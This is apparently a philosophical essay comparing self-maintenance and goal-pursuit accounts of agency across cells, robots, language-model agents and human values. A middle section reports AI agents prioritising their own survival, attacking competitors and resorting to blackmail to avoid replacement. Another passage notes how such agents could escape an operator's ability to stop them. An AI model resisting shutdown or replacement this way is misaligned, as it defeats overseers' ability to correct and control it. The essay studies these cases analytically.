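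We can see how the robot differs from a bacterium by giving each everything it would otherwise have to fetch. Once the robot is permanently plugged into the mains, nothing in it depends on its own activity. A bacterium in an endless supply of sugar no longer needs to swim, but its metabolism still has to rebuild the membrane, and the membrane still has to hold the metabolism together. The bacterium therefore has a loop of dependence inside it as well as one that runs through its surroundings. This inner loop is not enough for agency, since *Buchnera* has one and arguably doesn't act, but it gives the bacterium an individuality that the robot lacks.

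Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, set a stricter standard. They argue that an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware, and that any agency it seems to have belongs to the people who made it. In an organism, they say, function cannot be separated from particular materials, whereas software is independent of the hardware that runs it. They also require a history, because every organism comes from an earlier organism, while a flame can start spontaneously.

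Their point about hardware is correct for existing computers, but it doesn't show that no machine could build and repair its own parts. The requirement that an agent have a history is harder to defend. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from bottled ingredients, it would have no parent but would starve without sugar like any other bacterium. Enactivists who derive norms from a system's present organisation, as Barandiaran does, have no reason to deny that it acts.

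### Language models and the three conditions

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of error that people have chosen. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which they updated in 2025, judge such models by the three conditions of the 2009 definition:

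- **Individuality: not met.** The model's activity neither produces nor sustains it. It is also hard to say which thing the individual would be. The candidates are the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing.
- **Normativity: not met.** The measure of error comes from outside, and the model isn't at risk of breaking down if it answers badly. It can often find its mistakes when someone asks, but does not notice them otherwise.
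- **Interactional asymmetry: partly met.** The model responds to a prompt and keeps no internal state afterwards. But it also takes its own output as further input, and developers can use this to let it influence what it does next.

"Transforming Agency" concludes that a language model is an automaton, a "library-that-talks". Its text is structured like purposeful speech because the model learned from text written by people with purposes.

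Some of their premises concern how a model is organised and others concern what it can do. Only the first kind has held up well:

| Premise | Kind | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not produce or sustain itself | Organisation | Still true |
| People supply its objective | Organisation | Still true of training, though some agents have no assigned task |
| Its own activity does not keep it in existence | Organisation | Still true of the model, though some experiments add a budget that can run out |
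| It has no lasting memory | Capability | False of agents that store and retrieve memories |
| It acts only when someone prompts it | Partly both | False of agents that wake on a timer |
| It does not notice its own mistakes | Capability | False of agents that test and correct their work |
| It plans poorly and scores far below people on agent tasks | Capability | Out of date |

Barandiaran and Almendros worried that small errors would accumulate when nobody was supervising. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of success and nothing corrects the failures, a 34-step task has only about an even chance of succeeding. Agents now avoid much of this problem by checking as they go, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025 Barandiaran and Almendros considered it an open question whether language models could even operate "as if" they were agents,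 but the models can now do so for many tasks.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about memory and initiative from six agents based on language models, which ran for about twelve weeks with internet access and no assigned task. After ten weeks, the main part of one agent's memory contained 2,690 statements and named things, joined by 10,210 links. A timer woke the agents, and they could later change its interval. An agent that changes the interval modulates its own coupling with the environment, so it has a much better claim to interactional asymmetry than a bare language model does.

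Enactivists still classify language models as non-autonomous. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) do so in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, where they discuss recent agents, including those built on OpenClaw, the platform that Masumori and colleagues adapted. Their claim that the agents' interactions don't take place without human prompting is too strong, because some agents wake on a timer. But they rely mainly on the premises about organisation, which greater skill does not affect, so enactivists can't cite a model's failures as evidence for their verdict either.

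### Agents that can run out of money

Several researchers have tried to give software something to lose. In OpenLife, every use of the language model costs money from a fixed monthly budget, and Masumori and colleagues count running out of money as death. They also removed default instructions that discouraged the agents from preserving themselves. Early on, a five-minute timer woke one agent dozens of times a night, which used up most of its daily budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then chose the name sami and rewrote the file describing who it was, with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

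Masumori and colleagues report that the agents earned a first income from outside. They claim that the budget makes persistence a norm for the agents, but they don't claim to have created artificial life. People still open the agents' accounts and repair failures. The budget also imitates precariousness more than it produces it, because the researchers chose to count an empty account as death and could choose otherwise.

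The agent's files come closer to an inner loop. Each time the agent wakes, it reads descriptions of itself that it wrote earlier, and it may revise them for the next time. This closes the loop, since the files shape the agent that rewrites them. The loop is not precarious, however, because the files would remain on the disk unchanged if the agent never woke again.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to secure individuality with cryptography. The agent is a small neural network on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain under shared rules. A fixed formula computes all 416 of the network's weights from a private key, a secret number that the agent uses to sign its actions. At every step, the blockchain's computers check a proof that the weights still match the key and reject the step if someone has replaced them.

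The agent must also keep its balance above 10,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency, because under the rules it can take no further steps once the balance falls to that level. Each step costs 10,000 units. In the longest run, the agent started with 12,000,000 units and took 168 steps, which left it with 10,320,000, enough for 32 more. The experiment used a test network, where the currency has no value.

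Suzuki goes through the three conditions and makes limited claims:

- **Individuality:** the agent has a persistent identity that others can check, but it does not produce itself. The same key could also start agents on other blockchains, each with its own history, so the key doesn't pick out a single individual.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** an extension lets the agent begin its own queries, but it receives its answers from a cooperative partner.
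- **Normativity:** the agent halts when its money runs out, but Suzuki concedes that a halting rule wired in from outside does not give it a norm of its own.

The operator supplies the money and can stop the agent by not submitting its next step, or seize it by copying the key. The agent earns nothing and pays the same price for every step, so it would last for the same number of steps whatever its network computed, whereas a bacterium that swims well lives longer. Suzuki warns that adding earnings, protected keys and replication together would remove the operator's present means of stopping such an agent. Before anyone adds all three, Suzuki wants there to be a way for a group to vote to pause the agent.

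Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, use a looser standard, synthetic precariousness. An artefact meets it if it regulates conditions for its own continuation, if those conditions can fail partly because of what it does, and if changes in those conditions affect its later behaviour. Suzuki's agent would probably not qualify, because its choices don't affect its solvency. Chen and Chen find six existing systems that meet the standard. In one, four language-model agents lose power every turn and must get more to avoid shutting down permanently when it reaches zero. In another, an agent that loses its health can do nothing until it is revived.

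Researchers built a simulated agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When they reset its body so that damage did not carry over, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected how long the agent lasted. The experiment shows that the agent's speech can affect its survival within the simulation. It doesn't show that the agent sustains the processes that make it up, because the program supplies the body and defines what counts as its death.

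### Building needs into the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards, so it looks like a promising way to give a machine norms. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the source of its standards. A thermostat-like controller can register how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can also discover from an action's much later consequences that the action was a mistake. In both cases, however, someone else has chosen the standard. Rafiee and Sutton see a partial resemblance to enactivism here, but say that full autonomy "remains unrealized".

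One way to bring the standard closer to the machine is to reward it for looking after itself. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, bases this idea on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. The machine tracks variables such as its temperature and remaining energy, each with a preferred range, and its reward is

reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

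where λ sets how much the machine's condition matters compared with its task. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability, but the formula guarantees that only if λ is large enough. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by working until it overheats, at a cost of 3, or 1 point by resting at no cost. If λ is 2, working scores 4 and the robot overheats. If λ is 4, working scores −2 and it rests. The designer who sets λ therefore decides how much the robot's condition matters.

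The variables can still track something real, because an overheated motor may fail. The proposal gives a machine the ability to regulate itself, which is part of what the 2009 definition requires. But the proposal only imitates self-produced norms. Candia-Rivera accepts this, writing that artificial systems have computational proxies for concern and no "existential concern" of their own.

### Does motivation need mortal hardware?

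Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that no reward function in an ordinary computer can produce real motivation. Kiefer's concern is whether an AI system could share human values in its underlying motives, and not only in its behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. A digital computer forces its components into clearly separate states, so that small random fluctuations in the hardware make no difference to the program.
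2. In living things, fluctuations at small scales help to generate behaviour at larger ones. What happens in the body and what happens in the mind are the same process under two descriptions.
3. Desires and values depend on this connection. They require "mortal computation", in which the software lives or dies with its hardware.

Kiefer compares a digital program to a sign made of flaming letters. The fire spells out the message, but it would burn just as well in any other shape.

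On this view, rewarding a simulated agent for staying within healthy limits does not help, because the program still fixes how the agent interprets the reward. A cleaning robot that earns points when its camera detects no mess might switch the camera off. Kiefer admits that people do something similar when they take drugs for pleasure, but holds that living things can also change the deeper settings that govern what they want, for example by changing their habits. A simulated agent could not rationally change the most basic rules of its program.

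Having a level it can't change doesn't distinguish a computer from a brain, because a brain can't change the laws of physics that govern it. The agents in OpenLife can rewrite the files that guide their behaviour, though not every level beneath them. Kiefer therefore has to rely on the claim that physical fluctuations are essential to desire. The paper supports this claim with analogies and theories of self-organisation, but not with an experiment in which removing the fluctuations removes motivation.

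Even if Kiefer is right, mortal hardware would not by itself meet the self-maintenance criterion. Engineers can build chips that use the random motion of heat to compute. These chips would join software to hardware in the way Kiefer wants, but they would not repair themselves or produce their own parts. Kiefer also treats fire as an elementary form of life, whereas enactivists exclude it because it does not regulate itself. Kiefer denies that agency is essentially self-preservation at all costs, and compares rigid devotion to one's present form to cancer. The proposal is therefore more about what a motive is made of than about whether a system maintains itself. It leaves room for artificial agents, and Kiefer thinks heat-driven computing could already achieve the required connection between software and hardware on a small scale.

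### Protecting oneself and maintaining oneself

Some AI systems already act to avoid being shut down. Masumori and colleagues cite a simulation in which language-model agents put their survival before their assigned tasks when resources were short, and even attacked competitors. They also cite Anthropic's report of models that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. They suggest that AI systems may already have the impulse to maintain themselves and mainly lack a setting in which to act on it.

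A machine may protect itself only as a means to another goal. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to maximise the number of parcels that arrive. It predicts that it will deliver 100 more if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent the switch-off. Now suppose that a newer robot would take its place and deliver 200. The same goal then gives the old robot a reason to let itself be replaced, because it protected itself only to get more parcels delivered.

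A bacterium's need to maintain itself doesn't depend on a calculation of this kind. It has no idea of death and no plan to avoid it, but it would fall apart if its metabolism stopped. A language model that resorts to blackmail may represent its replacement in detail, yet its weights are stored in files that would stay intact if it did nothing. Trying to protect itself and depending on its own activity to exist are therefore separate properties, and a system can have either one without the other. Evidence of self-protection is relevant to the goal-pursuit criterion because it shows what a system pursues, but testing for self-maintenance requires stopping the system's activity and seeing what remains.

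Self-maintenance and goal pursuit could coincide in an agent that paid for its own server after its owners had abandoned it. If it stopped earning, the hosting company would shut it down, and nobody would waive the bill. Its continued running would then depend on what it did, much as a firm's survival depends on staying solvent. But if a stranger began to pay the bill, the program would keep running without having to do anything. Like the robot vacuum cleaner, it would maintain itself only through a loop in its environment, with no internal processes that sustain one another.

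Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine should concern its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. A machine that only keeps its battery charged has the same problem as the vacuum cleaner. A machine that maintained its hardware would be most like a cell, but it would have to repair and replace its own parts. Maintaining competence is more practical for software, because an agent's skills could be made to decay unless it kept using them, as the simulated habits of Egbert and Barandiaran do. The skills would still depend on use if electricity were free, but a programmer could end that dependence by switching off the decay, which nobody can do for a cell. Enactivists who accept habits as a basis for agency would have to decide whether that difference matters, since the system does depend on its own activity as long as nobody changes the program.

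## Is agency a fact about a system or a choice made by its observer?

To judge whether a robot vacuum cleaner maintains itself, we first have to decide whether its charging dock is part of it, and engineers could reasonably decide either way. Enactivists hold that nobody has to make this decision for a bacterium, because its own processes determine what belongs to it. If they are right, some systems would be agents even if nobody described them. But if an observer has to supply the boundary or the goal, calling something an agent may only be a useful way of describing it.

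### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that observers cannot supply every boundary. They build on Jonas's account of artefacts, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A clock is a single thing only because people treat certain parts as a clock and remember to go on doing so.
2. People can do this only if they themselves persist as individuals.
3. If a person were an individual only because an observer treated her as one, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.
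4. Some individuals must therefore mark themselves off from their surroundings.

The regress in step 3 is vicious if an individual exists only once someone has actually drawn its boundary. No observer could then draw a boundary until somebody had drawn hers, so nobody could begin. Some endless series are harmless. Every whole number has a successor, for example, but no number needs its successor in order to exist.

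Defenders of the goal-pursuit criterion can reject the premise that an observer must exist before there can be an agent. Dennett counts a system as a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and this can be true even when nobody is making predictions, just as a road can be wide enough for a lorry even if no lorry ever uses it. On this view, a person is an agent because an observer *could* usefully describe her as one.

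Even if we accept the premise, the argument shows only that at least one individual marks itself off. If human beings did so, they could draw the boundaries of everything else, including bacteria, and the regress would stop. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore need a separate reason to think that bacteria mark themselves off, and they find it in the mutual dependence of a cell's processes.

### Four choices of reference frame

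Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of whom study reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, reach the opposite conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that someone makes before judging the system. They start from the 2009 conditions but count four, because they separate having a goal from adapting behaviour to it.

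| Condition | What someone must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick may or may not count as part of the person wielding it. |
| Source of action | Which variables go into the causal model | A system may count as an agent with one set of variables but not with another. |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have exactly that as its goal. |
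| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes. |

In a learning program that contains a neural network, we can count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Jiang, whose work Abel and colleagues cite, proved that important quantities, including which policy is best, depend on where we draw this boundary.

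According to a classical result about inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Researchers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out uninteresting goals.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a reference frame mathematically or formally prove that agency depends on one.

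### Does the argument reach the 2009 definition?

Abel and colleagues restate individuality as having a boundary and normativity as having goals. This drops the requirement in Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 conditions that the system produce its own boundary and norms. The omission matters because Barandiaran and colleagues already agree that an observer can divide up a scene however she likes, though her choice doesn't change the boundary the system produces. They propose mutual dependence as a reason to prefer one division, and Abel and colleagues do not discuss it.

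The argument about goals has a similar gap. The broken thermostat illustrates that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, but enactivists already believe this and look for norms in what a system needs. The protocell that Barandiaran and Egbert modelled dies without enough food, whatever goal an observer attributes to it. Someone still has to decide whether a need amounts to a goal, but this is the old difficulty of getting from "needs" to "ought", not a choice among endlessly many goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

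The fourth claim is about a different property with the same name. Abel and colleagues ask whether a system's inputs affect its outputs, while the 2009 definition calls a change adaptive if it helps to maintain the system. A version of their worry still applies to the definition, because whether a change helps can depend on the period we consider. For example, a fever may weaken a patient at first but help to clear an infection within days.

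Their claim about the source of action does apply to the accounts it criticizes. Kenton and colleagues state that their causal test depends on the choice of variables. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that whether a system modulates its coupling with the environment often depends on how someone models it.

Even together, the four claims don't establish the conclusion, because it covers every system and they cover only "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or some cases. Some systems might still count as agents under any reasonable frame, and organisms are obvious candidates.

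A verdict that depends on a frame need not be arbitrary. A train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and a physicist can work out either speed from the other. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for converting verdicts about agency from one frame to another. But they suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well each one helps predict or explain behaviour. If one frame did much better than its rivals, choosing it would be no more arbitrary than choosing the better of two theories.

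The argument is strongest against goal-pursuit tests, and some defenders of those tests already accept much of it. McGregor and colleagues, for example, treat the intentional stance as optional.

### What counts as a process, and as dependence?

Mutual dependence also leaves some choices to the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues call it an "objective criterion" for picking out an individual from a set of processes, but someone must first choose the set. They also count several relations as dependence. One process may keep another stable, provide it with matter or energy, or limit how it can operate, and they leave room for more sophisticated kinds.

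Where the individual's boundary falls also depends on the period the investigator chooses. Suppose she asks which processes in a man's body would stop within an hour if another one stopped. His heartbeat and breathing depend on each other over that period. His kidneys need his heartbeat, but his heart can keep beating for days after his kidneys fail. The kidneys therefore depend on the loop without supporting it, so the criterion leaves them outside the individual. Over a month, the criterion includes them. Over ten years, it may also include the farmers who feed him, if he is the only doctor in a remote village.

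Once an observer has chosen the period and the kind of dependence to consider, the system determines the answer. Some answers stay the same across many such choices. A cell's membrane and metabolism form a loop of dependence over any period long enough for either to break down, whereas the pen, paper and lamp on a desk do not form one over any period. The criterion therefore gives observers much less freedom than Abel and colleagues suggest, though more than the phrase "objective criterion" implies.

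*A Matter of Time* offers another reason to think that self-production is a real feature of organisms. Several research traditions have converged on it, including autopoiesis, models of self-sustaining chemistry, and theories of how cells read their own genes. This agreement is some evidence, but most of these researchers were trying to describe living things, so we would expect their descriptions to overlap.

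McGann defends a middle position within enactivism. An observer's interests and skills affect what she notices, so there is rarely a single complete description of what someone is doing. A person who stays silent in a committee meeting may be following a private plan, the duties of a role and the customs of the room all at once. These norms still limit which accounts make sense, so describing the silence as an action isn't merely convenient. McGann also sees nothing in the individuality condition that rules out overlapping individuals. The doctor and the village could then both be individuals, and the investigator would not have to choose between them.

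### Attempts at a mathematical definition

In 2016, McGregor objected that Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of agency was difficult to formalise, and proposed interpreting systems from outside, using Dennett's intentional stance. This difficulty matters because Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a test that investigators could apply almost automatically. Several recent proposals try to describe more precisely what happens inside an agent.

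Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reply to McGregor's objection by saying that predicting a system's behaviour does not explain how the system works. They set aside how a system draws its own boundary and ask how an action begins. This question leads to its own regress. A muscle contracts because a nerve fires, the nerve fires because of earlier brain activity, and no event in the series is clearly the first.

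They look for the start in the relation between two levels. A higher-level property, such as the temperature of a gas, cannot change unless something changes at the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues prove that such a property has no influence of its own. If x is the lower-level state and the higher-level property is X = b(x), then

next x = p(x, X) = p(x, b(x))

Here p is the law that governs the lower level. The right-hand side contains only x, so we can leave X out without losing anything.

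To give the higher level some influence, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of symbols that x does not determine and that changes by a law of its own. The list specifies an equation, and the lower level adjusts itself until the equation holds. Suppose X doubles a number, Y adds 3, and the equation requires the two steps to give the same result in either order. Starting from 5, adding first gives 16 and doubling first gives 13, so the error is 3. The lower level can remove the error by adjusting Y until it adds nothing. If the list then changes to a different equation, a new error may appear and set the system moving again. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that changes the list with the "I" that begins an action.

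They show that such a system is mathematically possible and that x alone does not determine what it does. But this result depends on leaving the list out of x. A real machine has to store the list somewhere, perhaps as voltages or molecules. If we count that store as part of the lower-level state, a single law covers the whole system and their first proof applies again. Whether the higher level makes a difference therefore depends on how the modeller sorts the variables, the same problem as in the third equation of the 2009 paper.

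The structure Ohmura and colleagues describe is not very demanding either. A heating system has something similar if its timetable keeps two rooms equally warm by day and lets one cool at night. The researchers concede that it isn't yet clear how a system would determine "meaningful" goals for itself.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, give roles to both the system and the observer. In their framework, small-scale events inside an agent produce a few large-scale variables, and these variables limit what the small-scale events can do next. Meanwhile, an observer summarises the same events in her own way and builds a model from her summary. Horibe and Suzuki define two gaps:

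- The internal gap is the difference between the state that the system anticipates and the one that occurs.
- The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of them.

On this view, a system is an agent if and only if it has the loop between small and large scales and its organisation does not come from an outside designer. A stone has no loop. A Watt governor has only half the loop, because its arms control the steam valve but it does not compress information. A language model has the whole loop, but people set its objective. A bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent, and a human has the most agency.

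One of their main examples is *E. coli*, which suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually precedes a loss of oxygen. After experimenters reversed this pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This is good evidence that the response is not fixed. But the change occurred in a lineage over generations, so it does not establish that a single bacterium reorganises its own dynamics.

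The external gap also seems an odd sign of agency. If biologists learned exactly how a bacterium works, their model would match its dynamics, but the bacterium would not have changed. Horibe and Suzuki answer that the gap concerns how a system's organisation arises, not how well anyone can predict it. In that case, agency depends on the system's origin, and a bacterium that chemists assembled from bottled ingredients might fail the test. Horibe and Suzuki propose their criterion without proving it and admit that the available measures for applying it are still external evaluations.

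*A Matter of Time* deals more directly with choosing a period. It starts with a diagram of which processes produce and maintain which others, then gives each process its own delay. A catalyst, for example, acts on one timescale and needs replacing on another. The investigator must therefore specify the periods that the 2009 definition omits.

*A Matter of Time* derives weaker kinds of organisation by deleting arrows from the diagram, and uses them to separate four conditions. An autonomous system regenerates the structures that keep it going, and a goal-directed system tends to preserve its viability. An agent also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. An open-ended system can also change the norms that define its future viability. A virus on its own is not even autonomous, though it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host.

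The paper then turns the diagram into a network of probabilities. It calls this network only "one admissible stochastic realization" and does not prove that the diagram determines it. Experiments would have to establish whether a real cell matches the diagram. None of the three proposals yet provides the automatic test that Barandiaran and colleagues wanted.

### One category, two or a family of uses?

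Some biologists and philosophers think the concept of agency is not needed to explain simple organisms. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes a critique by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who call biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that the term either renames something biologists already study or invokes a vague power that explains nothing. On their view, saying that a hare fled from a fox "because of its agency" adds nothing to an account of the mechanisms that made it run.

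DiFrisco also points out that the word "agency" gets its meaning from the way people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and it is unclear how to apply the word where these are absent. The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond in different ways.

The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that by "agency" she and her colleagues mean a physical capacity that involves no conscious desire or intention. They define it as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. This is close to the 2009 definition. Henry Potter, who also defends the concept, thinks the best way to make it scientific is to develop measurements for its different dimensions.

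The self-maintenance criterion suggests experiments, such as testing whether metabolism guides a bacterium's swimming. But DiFrisco could accept the results and describe them without mentioning agency. To justify using the word, defenders of the criterion need to show that the systems it picks out have more in common than self-maintenance.

Natural categories usually pass this test. If we learn that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, we can infer much about its skeleton, its blood and how it feeds its young. Learning that a system meets one criterion of agency tells us much less about whether it meets the other, as the ion-pumping protocell and the chess engine show. The two criteria also support different predictions. A self-maintaining system will decay if its activity stops, while a system that pursues goals skilfully will probably find another route if someone blocks the first. The evidence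 therefore favours treating self-maintenance and goal pursuit as two categories rather than one.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends a single category of natural and artificial agents, whose essential property is the ability to model what would happen if they took different actions. This would group people with chess engines that search ahead, but it would probably exclude the protocell, one of the enactivists' clearest examples. The definition therefore achieves a single category by leaving out much of what the enactivists wanted to explain.

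Ohmura and colleagues instead arrange agency in four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. The protocell does not fit this order well either. Its needs come from its own organisation, which resembles generating a goal, but it cannot switch goals.

Everyday and scientific uses of "agent" are looser than either criterion. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to start from intentional human action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Starting from bacteria has the reverse problem, because an account that fits swimming towards sugar leaves out deliberation. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell is wary of all-or-nothing definitions of agency. The word "agent" may have a family of related uses with no single feature in common. If so, observers have some choice about which use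 to adopt, but they must still find out whether a particular system rebuilds its own parts, or whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and they could be wrong about both.

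## Which criterion fits human beings as holders of values?

Both camps count ordinary human beings as agents, so no ordinary person is a counterexample to either criterion. Human beings are still a useful test, because a good account of agency should help explain what it is to have values. A value, in the everyday sense, is something a person cares about and will make sacrifices for, such as her children or her faith. A value-holder is a being that has values of its own, whether or not it is currently acting on them.

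A criterion that fits human value-holders should meet four requirements:

- It counts ordinary people.
- It separates their values from tics and compulsions. A man who goes back twenty times a night to check that his door is locked, and wishes he could stop, does not value checking.
- It allows values that cost their holder dearly.
- It keeps counting people who cannot act, such as a patient under anaesthetic.

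### Why things matter to a person

Every living person has a body that continually rebuilds itself, so the self-maintenance criterion easily includes ordinary people. It also suggests that things matter to people because people can come to harm. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity.

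On this definition, what is good for an organism depends on its whole organisation. Di Paolo and colleagues imagine a mutation that leads an organism to treat poison as good. The poison is still bad for the mutant unless the mutation also changes its body so that it thrives on it. In the opposite case, a drug becomes good for a patient because her body changes. She takes rising doses until she needs the drug to live and can survive an amount that would kill most people.

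Di Paolo and colleagues also use a simulation to argue against locating values in a special part of the brain. They evolved a two-wheeled robot to seek lights and to produce an internal signal that rose as it got closer. The three simulated neurons that produced the signal responded positively to the left light sensor and negatively to the right one. The signal tracked the robot's progress only because the robot approached each light with its left sensor constantly lit and its right sensor lit for shorter and shorter intervals. When the researchers let the steering change in whatever way raised the signal, the robot ended up avoiding the light in a large circle. They grant that a module producing such a signal can work in a robot with rigid wiring and few possible behaviours. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to equate a person's values with activity in a reward centre.

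The account also explains why a Parkinson's tremor expresses no value, since the patient does not produce it to meet any need.

However, something can be good for a person without being one of her values. Vitamin D is good for people who have never heard of it. Enactivists can reply that a situation has meaning for an organism only if the organism responds to it, but this rules out only some of these cases. A person's body may respond to a shortage of salt by making her crave crisps, and we would not usually count salt among her values. What is good for a person and what she values differ most when she values something that is bad for her.

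### Values that cost a life

People sometimes act on their values without acting to stay alive. For example, a passer-by might jump into a freezing river to save a child and drown, a prisoner might refuse food until the government changes a law, and a woman of ninety might leave her farm to a nature reserve that will open only after her death.

If the 2009 definition counts only bodily processes as the ones an agent helps to maintain, the prisoner is an agent when she pulls up a blanket but not when she refuses a meal, even though the refusal may be the most deliberate thing she has ever done. Natural selection might explain why people are willing to die for their children, but enactivists who derive norms from an organism's present organisation can't use that explanation, because it appeals to the organism's ancestry.

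The bequest is harder to explain as self-maintenance than the hunger strike. The prisoner may live to see the new law, but when the reserve opens, none of the old woman's processes will be left to maintain. She might enjoy thinking of herself as a friend of wildlife, and the bequest supports that self-image while she lives. But suppose she had to choose between a reserve that would thrive although she died believing it had failed, and one that would fail although she died believing it would thrive. If she chose the thriving reserve, she would be giving up the comforting belief for the sake of the birds.

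### Norms that only forbid

Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, objects that self-maintenance also provides too little guidance. Enactivists define norms by the conditions under which a system can persist, so their norms are "purely proscriptive". They rule out some states but do not rank the rest. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, for example, the normative field is zero throughout the viable region.

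People pursue most of what they value while their survival is not at stake. A healthy woman with a free afternoon could practise the piano or lie on the sofa, and neither would be better if persistence were the only standard, because both would leave her alive and well. Barrett adds that by Di Paolo's definition of behaviour, whatever a system does while it is safely viable may not count as behaviour, in which case her piano practice would not be an action.

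Barrett raises a similar problem about growth. In Barrett's reading of Di Paolo, an autonomous system only restores its old organisation after a disturbance. The repaired version may happen to be an improvement, but the system never aims at a new version of itself. People, however, often set out to become different, for example by training as nurses or learning to be patient. Enactivists could add norms for what to pursue, but to Barrett such norms seem to conflict with autonomy, presumably because a standard for what a system should become cannot simply be derived from what it already is.

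One possible repair is to rank viable states by their margin of safety, so that a system does better the further it is from danger. This would give the woman a reason to choose between the piano and the sofa, but probably a bad one. It would also make mountaineering a mistake, however much the climber loved it. A larger margin of safety still offers only more continued existence, which Barrett doubts can account for creativity and enjoyment.

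### More than one self to maintain

Di Paolo and colleagues think that a person has more than one identity to maintain. They follow Varela, who described the organism as a "meshwork of selfless selves", including the immune system, the nervous system and, in human beings, a self that depends on language and social life. This social self can set aims for the body, as when someone decides to diet or to put up with the pain of a yoga class. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore reject Andreas Weber's apparent view that every value ultimately derives from metabolism. When someone tries to end her life while her body works to keep her alive, they see a conflict between levels of value within one person.

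This handles the hunger strike much better. The prisoner may have belonged to a political movement for years, and her friendships, daily routine and understanding of her past may all depend on it. Eating would keep her body going but damage that identity.

If an enactivist can always invent an identity after the fact to fit a behaviour, the self-maintenance criterion excludes nothing. For example, we could say that someone who taps her pen in meetings is maintaining her identity as a pen-tapper. McGregor and colleagues found the same problem with goals.

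Enactivists can avoid this by applying their own test for autonomy, so that an identity counts only if its processes would run down without one another's support. To test the prisoner's identity, we could ask what would happen to her friendships and plans if she left the movement. If the woman in the meeting stopped tapping her pen, probably nothing else in her life would change. The wider theory therefore still excludes some things, but not always the right ones:

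| Case | Is it one of the person's values? | Does it maintain an identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing activist on hunger strike | Yes | Probably |
| Passer-by who jumps into the river | Yes | Not clearly. He may never have thought of himself as brave. |
| Bequest to the nature reserve | Yes | Only while the woman is alive |
| Checking the door twenty times a night | No | Possibly. Each check relieves the man's anxiety and makes the next more likely. |
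| Tapping a pen | No | No |

The hunger strike would also be a less favourable case for the theory if the prisoner had no political history. She might become an activist only through the strike, in which case she had no activist identity to preserve when she began. Barrett's objection about growth applies here too. He accepts that recognising several selves enriches the theory, but points out that each self's only norm is still its own persistence.

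A more promising reply comes from what Di Paolo and colleagues write about play. They take up a puzzle from the developmental psychologist Margaret Donaldson, who asked how people can keep inventing goals, such as breaking sporting records, and then care about them passionately. Donaldson describes how a person's concern can widen in stages:

- what is happening here and now
- the recent past, the near future and other places
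- events at any time or place, whether or not they involve the person herself
- matters with no time or place, such as abstract ideas

The old woman's concern for the reserve belongs to the third of these stages. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that play helps people move between the stages, because players learn to detach a meaning from one situation and attach it to another. They also note that animals play only when nothing urgent threatens their survival. Play therefore occurs in exactly the situations where, on Barrett's reading, viability norms do not determine what to do.

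This is a plausible sketch of how someone could come to care about a world without her in it, though Di Paolo and colleagues call their ideas about play speculative. But if players can give value to a goal that makes no difference to their viability, then viability no longer explains why the goal is valuable. Di Paolo and colleagues say they do not know how a person's different kinds of value combine into a single self, or whether there could be genuine values without autopoiesis.

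### How goal pursuit handles costly ideals

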